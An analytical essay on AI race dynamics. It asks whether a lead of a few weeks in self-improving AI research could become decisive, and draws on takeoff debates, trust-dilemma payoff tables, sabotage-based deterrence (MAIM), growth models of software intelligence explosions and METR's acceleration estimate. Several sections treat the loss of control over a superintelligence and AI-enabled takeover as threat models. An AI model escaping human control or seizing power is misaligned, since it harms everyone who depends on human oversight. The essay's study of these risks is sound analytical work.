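Christiano shares Hanson's gradualism but expects far more from AI itself. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. In his view, before any company has an incredibly intelligent AI, there will be AIs nearly as good. Those would already have transformed the economy, and would give their owners almost as much military capability.

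The same reasoning applies to self-improvement. AI that is mediocre at improving AI should come before AI that is great at it. Companies will use the mediocre kind as soon as it helps, so they will have made many of the easier improvements before the great kind arrives. If so, a company that is slightly ahead will have a slightly better AI, and will face rivals and governments that have been using powerful AI for some time.

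History mostly supports him. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* judges that large, sudden jumps in technology are rare. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson similarly wrote that very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. But multiplying those three small chances would be wrong because, as a commenter replied, an AI that could improve itself would be a broadly useful technology and might well advance in jumps for that reason.

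In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that there are nearly always precursors but denied that they have to matter much. About an hour before the first nuclear reactor reached a self-sustaining reaction in Chicago, there was a pile that almost did. He could not think of a cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He argued that an AI with 95% of the necessary technology might have far less than 10% of the impact.

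Yudkowsky's favourite example was evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have got nowhere near a tenth of the way there. Christiano replied that evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or invent things, so a small change could unlock a lot of unused potential. AI companies, he argued, *are* trying to make their models useful, and would be unlikely to overlook such an easy improvement for years. Yudkowsky answered that evolution had still produced a small change to the brain that opened up many new abilities at once, and AI researchers might find one too. The essay on Astral Codex Ten leaned towards Christiano on this point and advised readers not to put too much weight on the chimpanzee example.

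Even if Christiano is right, gradual progress doesn't guarantee a small gap. The leader would pass through every level of capability on the way up, but the follower could still be many levels behind. For a few weeks' lag to stay unimportant, progress has to be slow enough that little changes within those weeks. The slow takeoff Christiano predicted, with its four-year doubling of world output, still allows for extremely fast change at the end. He also gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

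### What the best model is worth without the rest

Dan Wang doubts that having the best model for a while would matter so much. In passages quoted by the Lowy Institute, he accepts that American reasoning models are more sophisticated but says that China is not years behind. If the US built a superintelligence, he thinks Chinese developers would probably be well placed to follow closely. He prefers to talk about winning "the AI future" rather than the AI race, because the race has no clear end point. He thinks a country needs good models but also has to spread them through its economy.

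For the United States, he thinks that means building more power plants, reviving manufacturing and working out how companies and workers can use AI. Otherwise China might do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck. If two countries have models a few weeks apart, but one takes years longer to get them into its factories, that delay should matter much more than the gap between the models.

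Yudkowsky similarly argued that an AI that designs vaccines in an hour would hardly speed up the process, because scientists can already design one in a day and most of the remaining time goes on bureaucracy. He drew a different conclusion from Wang, which was that little would visibly change until an AI became powerful enough to get around the bureaucracy altogether. His point about vaccines still supports Wang's argument for any AI less powerful than that.

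Sam Roggeveen, who quotes Wang, compares AI with the atomic bomb. Being first mattered enormously in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb before the United States. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made much difference in the Cold War. So the value of a lead depends partly on whether the two countries are already fighting for survival when one of them gets it. The United States and China have a long rivalry ahead of them, but they aren't at war.

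A much stronger country can also fail to get its way. Mateusz points to the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. In each of them, the United States had a far larger advantage than it has over China. Mateusz also cites North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently rejected every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, because no powerful country has much reason to conquer the island.

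ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes a serious reply to the argument from adoption, which is that China may be ahead in spreading AI, with its cheap and open models, but the United States is ahead in RSI and will soon pull away. On this view, China's lead in adoption brings benefits sooner, but the US lead in RSI will matter more. ChinaTalk finds the prediction reasonable, but adds that some Chinese developers are also working on self-improvement and not just on cheap products.

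Both sides could be right about different periods. Adoption takes years, so it should matter a lot in a contest that lasts for years. It would matter less if an AI could do serious damage through computer networks within weeks of its creation, since such an attack requires no new factories. But a leader that needed drones, missile defences or new power plants would, like its rival, depend on its economy to build them, and the rival might be better at it.

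### Which condition each argument denies

Whitfill argues that the leader cannot stop a follower from catching up by copying, at least while the leader is selling its best models. Hanson argues that one project could not keep or widen its lead when most improvements come from outside it and soon spread. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a project could do this, because each step takes more resources than the last, and they doubt that a small capability gap would bring decisive power. Christiano argues that a small gap would not bring much power, since the follower's slightly worse AI would be almost as useful in a war. Wang argues that having the best model would not bring power quickly either, because a country first has to put it to use.

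None of them rules out the remaining condition, that AI research speeds up enormously. Hanson and Christiano expected a great speedup, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the possibility open.

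## The case that racing for the lead defeats its own purpose

Someone can accept that the first country to build superintelligence would dominate all others and still think that racing to build it is a mistake. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind the race are the best reasons against racing. The title refers to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Shortly before the paper was written, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a similar programme for human-level AI.

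The argument that racing is self-defeating rests on two assumptions taken from advocates of racing and left undefended. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

If both assumptions hold, a country that races faces danger at every stage. Its rivals may attack to stop the project. If the project succeeds, the country may lose control of the AI it has built. If it keeps control, the few people in charge may no longer have to answer to anyone.

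### A lead worth attacking

If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was about to make their nuclear weapons useless, they would have a strong reason to stop it. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might risk a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, using cyberattacks or conventional missiles. They would have to act before the American AI project finished.

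Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be hard because the project would need enormous data centres, a great deal of electricity and many researchers. Or China might think its own chance of winning was good enough that it didn't need to go to war. That requires a very close race, in which neither side can spare time for safety.

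If Chinese spies can steal the research, the American lead disappears. Better security could prevent that, but it would also make an attack more attractive, because China would lose a peaceful way of keeping up.

A lead of a few weeks would normally be too small to start a war over. Chinese leaders would have reason to attack only if they expected a fast takeoff to turn those weeks into years' worth of progress. They would then have to act on a forecast, while the two countries' AI still looked about equally good. Governments rarely start wars on such evidence, though they might if they found the forecast convincing enough.

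### A lead in something nobody controls

Katzke and Futerman argue that the risk of losing control of a superintelligence is greater if it is as powerful as the advocates of racing think, though they don't say how likely a country is to lose control. Losing control of an AI that could defeat every army in the world would be catastrophic. Such an AI would also have to improve extremely fast, or other countries would keep up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop ways of controlling the AI, and methods that work on one generation may fail on a far more capable one.

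Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing leaves less time for safety work. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is the best available for half as long, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much of that work is testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer can't risk falling behind by stopping when it finds that the model is. In *AI 2027*, the committee gets such a warning and, in one of the endings, votes to continue.

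A lead in AI is worthless to a country if nobody can control the AI, so the value of winning depends on the chance of staying in control. A government that put that chance at 90% might still want to race. The danger of losing control exists whichever country builds the AI, so American restraint helps only if it makes China less likely to go ahead.

Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, the same advantage over other Americans as over China. That would make a coup much easier, and Katzke and Futerman doubt that any check on such power would hold. They add that a racing project would be hurried and secret, with no public say in it. This is a good answer to people who want to win to protect democracy, but a weaker one to a government that cares mainly about its own survival, which is how Katzke and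 Futerman assume governments behave.

### Why they call it a trust dilemma

Many people who dislike the race think it is unavoidable because they see it as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Katzke and Futerman think it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if it expects the other to. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs, in which higher numbers are better. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

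| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and nothing by holding back. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back, and also for both to race. With these numbers, the United States only needs to think there is more than about an 11% chance that China will hold back for holding back to be the better choice.

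That low figure comes from the large difference between 10 and 2. Someone who expects the winner to keep control, and its rivals not to attack, would rate winning alone much higher. If winning alone were worth 12, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma in steps. At first, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and they also lower the value of racing alone, as the previous section described. Even then, racing never does worse than holding back. They get a trust dilemma only by raising the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, to reflect the benefits of cooperation and a lower risk of war. The United States should then hold back if it thinks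 China is more than 33% likely to do the same. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the case for holding back depends heavily on cooperation actually working.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a government would reasonably build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of their own, they will build it. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to 5% would reverse the decision.

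### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to stop a country from using its lead even without an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state that sees a rival seeking dominance through AI will sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. If every government knows this, none gains much by racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

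The sabotage would begin with covert interference and escalate to open cyberattacks, then strikes on data centres, and finally attacks on other targets. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the largest data centres are expensive and hard to hide or put underground, and that most AI labs have poor security. They propose full RSI as one trigger for sabotage, and compare the strategy to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The strategy doesn't depend on retaliation, because its aim is to stop the project before anyone can use the result.

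Deterrence through the threat of sabotage would require the leading country to stay vulnerable. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says that people who prefer deterrence to a race might want to build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and to avoid the best cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what they are doing. Weaker cybersecurity would also make it easier for a follower to steal the leader's model. One defender of the strategy, replying to critics online, counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it also narrows the capability gap.

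### Whether a rival would notice in time

Companies automate AI research a little at a time, so no single step is as unmistakable as a nuclear attack or gives China an obvious reason to attack. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that a model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research. Even its developers can't predict how much better, and a foreign government has to judge from a distance. Inspections would help, but the threat of sabotage is supposed to persuade countries to accept them, and a state can't credibly threaten sabotage at a threshold it needs inspections to detect.

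Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. Nobody knows exactly how bad a cyberattack would have to be for the United States to respond with nuclear weapons, and nobody has tested that threshold by taking down the American power grid. Their point seems right, but a vague threat is more useful when both sides have time to see a crisis coming.

MIRI warns that full RSI might move too quickly for a rival to detect it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts put months to years between full RSI and superintelligence. Delaney thinks a gap of that length is about right for deterrence to work, because a much faster takeoff could catch China by surprise and a much slower one might never give the United States a decisive advantage.

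So deterrence is least reliable when a few weeks' lead matters most. If takeoff takes six weeks, Chinese intelligence has only that long to notice it, persuade the country's leaders and prepare an attack. The leaders might decide in advance to attack earlier and on weaker evidence, which would make war more likely without making the lead any safer. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models, but they blame the race for that danger.

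MIRI also doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a project. The Stuxnet computer worm probably hit only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have affected. AI developers could resume from an earlier copy of a damaged model. In the war games *Refining MAIM* describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress, though more slowly.

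Sabotage wouldn't permanently prevent superintelligence, but the delay could easily wipe out a short lead. A company three weeks ahead that loses a month to sabotage would be about a week behind. The leader can also sabotage the follower, and if both lose a month, the lead stays the same. A lead of a few weeks would then depend as much on who was better at sabotage as on who was better at AI research.

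China might also be too afraid of retaliation to try sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down, so the chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's guesses, but they suggest that the leader would have to take the risk seriously and that China could not count on deterrence working. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, is more dismissive and treats the theory as an example of the hype about military AI.

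### Lead on what, and for how long?

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower AI development but warned that a lead would let China "militarily dominate democracies", perhaps with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026) replied in *The Race to What?* that Amodei hadn't explained what China would have to lead on, by how much, or for how long.

China could have more AI in its factories while the United States has the better model for mathematics. An American company could release the best model in September, and a Chinese company could release a better one in October. Bauschard thinks a lead matters when it lets one side do something the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack that American systems couldn't detect or recover from.

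These questions are especially difficult for a lead of a few weeks, which might be long enough for a cyberattack but not for building a fleet of drones. A later section discusses how a software advantage could become military power.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of inconsistency for warning that AI might escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would stay obedient. This is a little unfair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies "even if they avoid those risks". Bauschard makes a stronger point when he says that China might take an overwhelming American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and act while it still can.

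### If the other side doesn't hold back

The usual reply is that if one country holds back, the other wins. Leavy (2026) makes this objection in the title *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Anthropic itself says that democracies have to lead in AI. Amodei thinks that not building AI could leave it to authoritarian powers and that building it too fast would be reckless. To avoid both, he would let democracies slow down only as much as their lead over China allows.

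Katzke and Futerman want both countries to hold back together, rather than one alone, and to check on each other through satellites, inspectors, whistleblowers and controls built into chips. They think the checks can be imperfect, because a country that fears the race has little reason to cheat. Arms control often fails because inspectors would see too many military secrets, but Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from ordinary AI.

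That expectation looks doubtful now. The companies that are automating AI research also sell AI to the public, and they can use the same models and chips for both. Satellite images of a data centre don't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training the next model. Katzke and Futerman conceded that verification would become harder if better algorithms made huge training runs unnecessary, and a software intelligence explosion might produce such algorithms.

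If cheating on an agreement for a few weeks could bring a decisive lead, inspectors would have to catch it within days. The agreement would therefore probably need to limit something that happens earlier and is easier to see. MIRI suggests limiting the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, because the rival is more likely to race if the country itself does. In 2025, they thought neither the US nor China was fully racing yet, and cited low government spending on frontier AI as part of the evidence. Chinese developers have since said publicly that they want self-improving AI. This doesn't mean that the Chinese government has decided to race, but it would make it harder for an American president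 to assume that China is holding back.

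## How a lag in weeks becomes a gap in capability

The arguments for and against racing all depend on how a lag in time translates into a gap in capability. A lab that is three weeks behind might be missing three weeks' worth of progress or three years' worth, depending on how fast research is going and how much of it the two labs share.

### When each lab works alone

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo reassesses his own earlier argument (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage). He suggests picturing two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The second car stays three seconds behind, but the distance between them grows as they speed up, from 30 metres at 10 metres per second to 90 metres at 30 metres per second.

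With AI labs, the seconds are the lag, the metres are the capability gap and the speed is the speed multiplier. Suppose the follower gets no help from the leader and goes through the same steps at the same pace, only later. Then:

capability gap = lag × speed multiplier

The table applies this to two lags, purely as an illustration, with "normal" meaning the pace before AI sped up research.

| Speed multiplier | Gap from a three-week lag | Gap from a seven-month lag |
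|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 weeks of normal progress | 7 months |
| 1.7 | 5 weeks | 1 year |
| 10 | 30 weeks | nearly 6 years |
| 50 | nearly 3 years | 29 years |

At 1.7 times normal speed, a three-week lead is still small. A seven-month lag at that speed produces a larger gap than a three-week lag at ten times normal speed.

The formula assumes a steady speed. Suppose instead that the leader goes from normal speed to ten times normal speed overnight. The follower, three weeks behind, is still working at normal speed, so the gap grows by nine weeks of normal progress every week. After three weeks the follower reaches the same point and speeds up too. By then the gap has grown from 3 weeks of normal progress to 30, and it stays at 30.

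The capability gap grows only while the leader is working faster than the follower, and it takes as long as the lag to reach its full size. A follower seven months behind, for example, would fall further behind for seven months.

A large gap could open even if research stopped accelerating. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that research running steadily at ten times its old speed would bring a decade of progress every year. The paper also predicts that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

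The same paper defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Because real AI systems improve in steps, a lag shorter than the generation time gives the leader an advantage only some of the time. If each lab needs two months to produce a new generation, a follower three weeks behind would have an older generation than the leader for three weeks, then the same generation for the next five or six. If a new generation took only a week, the follower would always be three generations behind.

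### When both labs use the same ideas

Most labs read the same papers, study each other's products and hire each other's staff. Kokotajlo represents this shared knowledge in his comparison as a strong wind that blows equally on both cars and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks a lot.

In the extreme case where the two labs share all new progress, the capability gap between them stays fixed, and the follower needs less time to cover it as research speeds up. Six months of normal progress takes 18 days at ten times normal speed and less than four days at 50 times. A three-week lag would shrink to about two days at ten times normal speed.

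Kokotajlo missed this effect in his original post. In 2019, he took up Christiano's suggestion that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have taken over the world. Germany in 1939, for example, would probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. If everything happened 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years should be enough. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that some project would be in a position to dominate the world.

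To explain how a project could keep such a lead, he imagined the top AI companies each keeping their discoveries secret while still using everything that others published. The company with the most secrets would have the most ideas to work with, so it would make new discoveries fastest and its stock of secrets would grow.

He mistook a growing stock of secrets for a lasting lead in time. If everyone is innovating ten times faster, a company needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. For a leader that produces only a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. Kokotajlo told a reader that the corrected argument pointed to nearly the opposite conclusion.

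How much the leader keeps secret therefore matters a great deal. Suppose again that the leader jumps to ten times normal speed, and that the follower will do the same once it reaches the same level of ability. But now part of the leader's progress reaches the follower immediately, and the follower has to work out the rest for itself.

| Share of progress kept secret | Gap once both labs have sped up | Lag |
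|---|---|---|
| All | 30 weeks of normal progress | 3 weeks |
| 90% | 16 weeks | 11 days |
| 50% | 5.5 weeks | 4 days |
| 10% | 3.3 weeks | 2 days |
| None | 3 weeks | 2 days |

Even a small amount of sharing has a large effect, because the shared ideas arrive at the leader's speed. If just a tenth of the leader's progress gets out, the gap shrinks by almost half. A follower that receives half of the leader's progress moves at about 5.5 times normal speed before its own research has sped up, and it needs only four days to reach the level at which its own AI takes over the research.

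This example has only one jump. If research continued to accelerate, the gap could keep growing, though more slowly than under complete secrecy. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company might win if it did 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He gives no calculation for that figure, and a takeoff of several years would allow far more time for secrets to accumulate than a single jump does.

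The table also assumes that the follower can use shared ideas at once. Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post that leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster, because they depend on people and institutions. If a secret always takes two months to get out, the leader holds two months' worth of secrets at normal speed and 20 months' worth at ten times that speed. When a reader of the review raised a similar point, Kokotajlo agreed that it would help the leader but was unsure whether it would help enough.

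Slow leaks hardly matter when the lead is only a few weeks. A follower three weeks behind gains nothing from a secret that takes two months to reach it, because it will have made the same discovery by then. Only something that reaches the follower within days, such as a published method or a stolen model, can close a lag that short.

Another reader asked whether dominance depends on being ahead in ideas or ahead in time, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" to the suggestion that it was ideas. It probably depends on both. If two labs share everything and research speeds up tenfold, the follower's AI is as far behind in quality as before, but the leader has only a tenth as long to use its advantage.

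### How AI progress feeds on itself

So far the speed multiplier has been an assumption. Eth and Davidson try to explain where it comes from in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They consider what happens after AI has fully automated AI research, with the stock of chips held fixed. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which do more research and improve the software further.

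In a simple example, one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. But the easiest improvements are gone, so the next doubling takes more papers. If it takes six, two AIs need three months to write them. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four AIs need four and a half months. Progress slows down even though the number of AIs doubles each time.

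Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two AIs can write those in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes even less time. In theory, the software would become infinitely efficient after eight months. Progress can therefore accelerate even though each improvement is harder to find than the last.

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether each doubling of software takes more or less than twice as much research as the one before. Eth and Davidson measure this with *r*, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative research. If each doubling takes exactly twice as much, *r* is 1 and progress continues at a steady exponential rate. If each takes more, *r* is below 1 and progress slows; if each takes less, *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates.

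Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets out a fuller version of the model. Leaving out the constants that set the scale, it has three equations:

d*S*/d*t* = *E*<sup>λ</sup> × *S*<sup>1−β</sup>

*E* = *L*<sup>α</sup> × *C*<sup>1−α</sup>

*L* = *S*

Here *S* is the level of the software, and d*S*/d*t* is how fast it improves. Research effort, *E*, combines the AI researchers' labour, *L*, with the compute they have for experiments, *C*, which stays fixed. In the last equation, labour grows in step with software.

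The Greek letters describe how well the loop works. Alpha (α) is the importance of labour relative to compute. Lambda (λ) is below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles what they achieve. Beta (β) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

To get from the length of one doubling to the length of the next, multiply by 2<sup>β−λα</sup>. If λα is larger than β, the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty and each doubling is shorter than the last. In this version, *r* is λα divided by β, so the turning point is again 1. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter *r* for a different quantity, though its turning point is also 1.)

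### Two identical labs, three weeks apart

Two hypothetical labs have the same chips and methods and no contact with each other. One automates its research three weeks before the other, and its software takes 30 days to double in quality for the first time. The table shows the ratio of the leader's software quality to the follower's at later points. The figures are illustrative and use the simpler version of the model, which doesn't account for duplicated work or fixed compute.

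| *r* | After 1 doubling by the leader | After 5 doublings | After 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 times (day 30) | 1.1 times (month 10) | 1.03 times (year 5) |
| 1 | 1.6 times (day 30) | 1.6 times (day 150) | 1.6 times (day 300) |
| 3 | 1.7 times (day 30) | 7 times (day 73) | 140 times (day 80) |

The follower is three weeks behind in every cell of this table. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, so the labs make less progress in each three-week period. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's tends towards 1, and the lead eventually gives almost no advantage, even though the follower is still three weeks behind. When *r* is 1, the number of doublings in three weeks is constant, so the ratio is too. When *r* is 3, each doubling takes only 63% as long as the last, and the leader soon completes several doublings in three weeks.

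Forethought counts any improvement as a doubling of software if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. A lab whose software is "seven times as good" therefore gets as much research done as if it had seven times as many AI researchers. That doesn't mean its AI is seven times as intelligent, which would be hard to define.

We can also convert these ratios into months or years of normal software progress. Eth and Davidson estimate that software was becoming twice as good about every six months before automation. At that rate, becoming 1.6 times as good takes about four months, seven times takes about 17 months, and 140 times takes a little over three and a half years.

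An *r* of exactly 1 would be a coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people might keep progress close to a steady rate by restricting it when it seems too fast and lifting the restrictions when it seems too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during COVID-19. If the restrictions applied equally to both labs, the ratio between them would stay roughly constant.

The allowances for duplicated work and fixed compute make a large difference. With Forethought's central values for them, an *r* of 3 shortens each doubling by 13%, compared with 37% without them. The leader in the example would then be about 2.3 times as good as the follower after five doublings, and about five times as good after ten, rather than 140 times. An *r* of 1.2, Forethought's central estimate, shortens each doubling by only about 3%.

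Because *r* is above 1, the gap will grow, but not necessarily quickly. For a follower only three weeks behind, slow growth may make little difference before something else ends the race.

Much the same mathematics applies to whole economies. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) observes that if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight. If growth accelerates as an economy gets larger, the ratio increases. The paper's most serious objection to its own argument is that countries copy each other's technology. Even OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early reasoning model, made similar systems easier to build, because it included a graph of how the model's performance improved with more compute for thinking.

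The two identical labs in the table never copy each other, so the table shows the most the leader could gain from acceleration alone. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models copying and compounding together. In its model, the technology gap between two economic blocs changes at a rate that depends partly on the size of the gap. The gap keeps growing if a larger gap helps the leader more than it helps the follower catch up, and it shrinks if copying is the stronger force.

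In simulations covering a wide range of assumptions, Sytsma finds both outcomes. A lead can compound even without AI improving itself, because wider use of AI produces data for better models and the profits pay for more hardware. But that process works through investment across a whole economy, so it would be of little help to a leader only a few weeks ahead.

### When the leader reaches a limit

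Research can make software only so efficient on a fixed stock of chips. As the software approaches this limit, *r* falls to zero and the leader's progress stops. The follower keeps improving until it reaches the same limit.

In the example where *r* is 3, suppose the limit is ten doublings. The leader reaches it on day 80, with software 140 times as good as the follower's. Two weeks later, the leader's software is still 32 times as good. The follower catches up a week after that, on day 101, three weeks after the leader reached the limit. Almost all of the catching up happens at the end, because the follower is then on the fastest part of the curve.

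A real lab would probably slow down more gradually. In its own simulations, Forethought reduces *r* by a fixed amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after only a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. If it starts at 3, it falls below 1 after two thirds of them. Once *r* is below 1, the leader's progress slows and its advantage soon begins to shrink.

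How far away the limit is remains very uncertain, and Forethought admits that much of its estimate is guesswork. It starts by comparing the computation needed to train an AI with what a human brain uses over a lifetime of learning. It guesses that the first AI able to automate research will need 100 to a million times as much as the brain. Software could close that gap, it guesses, and then become another 10,000 to ten billion times more efficient than human learning, with better data, better learning algorithms and AIs that share what they know directly. Together these two gains equal 6 to 16 years of AI progress at recent rates.

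Even a rough limit on available progress rules out some of the larger gaps. At 50 times normal speed, a seven-month lag would imply a 29-year gap, which is impossible if only 16 years of progress are available. The leader would reach the limit after 6 to 17 weeks, long before a follower seven months behind had started. The three-year gap from a three-week lag would still fit within the limit.

The leader may stop pulling away well before it reaches the limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that generation time probably has a minimum, since training and testing a new system always takes time. Once a lab reaches that minimum, it might improve by the same proportion with each generation. Progress would then be very fast but no longer accelerating. The gap would widen while the generation time was falling, hold steady once both labs had reached the minimum, and close when the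 leader ran out of improvements.

The two labs also may not have the same limit. Forethought lists several that are unrelated to the ultimate limits of intelligence, such as gaps in the training data or weaknesses in the AI that started the process. A follower with worse data might stop at a lower level and stay there. Unequal compute could also preserve a lead that would otherwise disappear.

### How much a few weeks could buy

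A three-week lag amounts to even one year of normal progress only if research runs at about 17 times normal speed for at least three weeks and almost none of the leader's progress reaches the follower in that time. At ten times normal speed, with half of the leader's progress shared, the same lag amounts to less than six weeks of normal progress.

A leader that meets those conditions still has to use its advantage before the follower catches up. In the example where *r* is 3, which is very favourable to the leader, its software is at least seven times as good as the follower's for about 26 days. If both labs have the same limit, the follower reaches it later than the leader by the length of the lag. A country seven months ahead would have the best software possible on its chips for seven months before its rival matched it. A three-week lead would be too short to finish any project that took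 longer than three weeks before the rival had equally good software.

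## How fast AI research is speeding up

The best public estimate is that AI progress inside Anthropic is now about twice as fast as it used to be. At that pace, a three-week lag equals about six weeks of normal progress. For the same lag to equal a year of normal progress, the pace would have to be about 17 times normal. How much a short lag matters therefore depends on how reliable the estimate is and whether progress keeps getting faster.

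### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for models it had not released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment for the study.

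In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to messier work, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Associated Press, 2026).

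The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Scores on this version rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that other assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

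When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. But public releases alone can hide an acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That view is much harder to defend when unreleased models are included, and adding the newest ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

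METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. From this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). This is the better number for the race argument, because only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI can lead to further speed-up.

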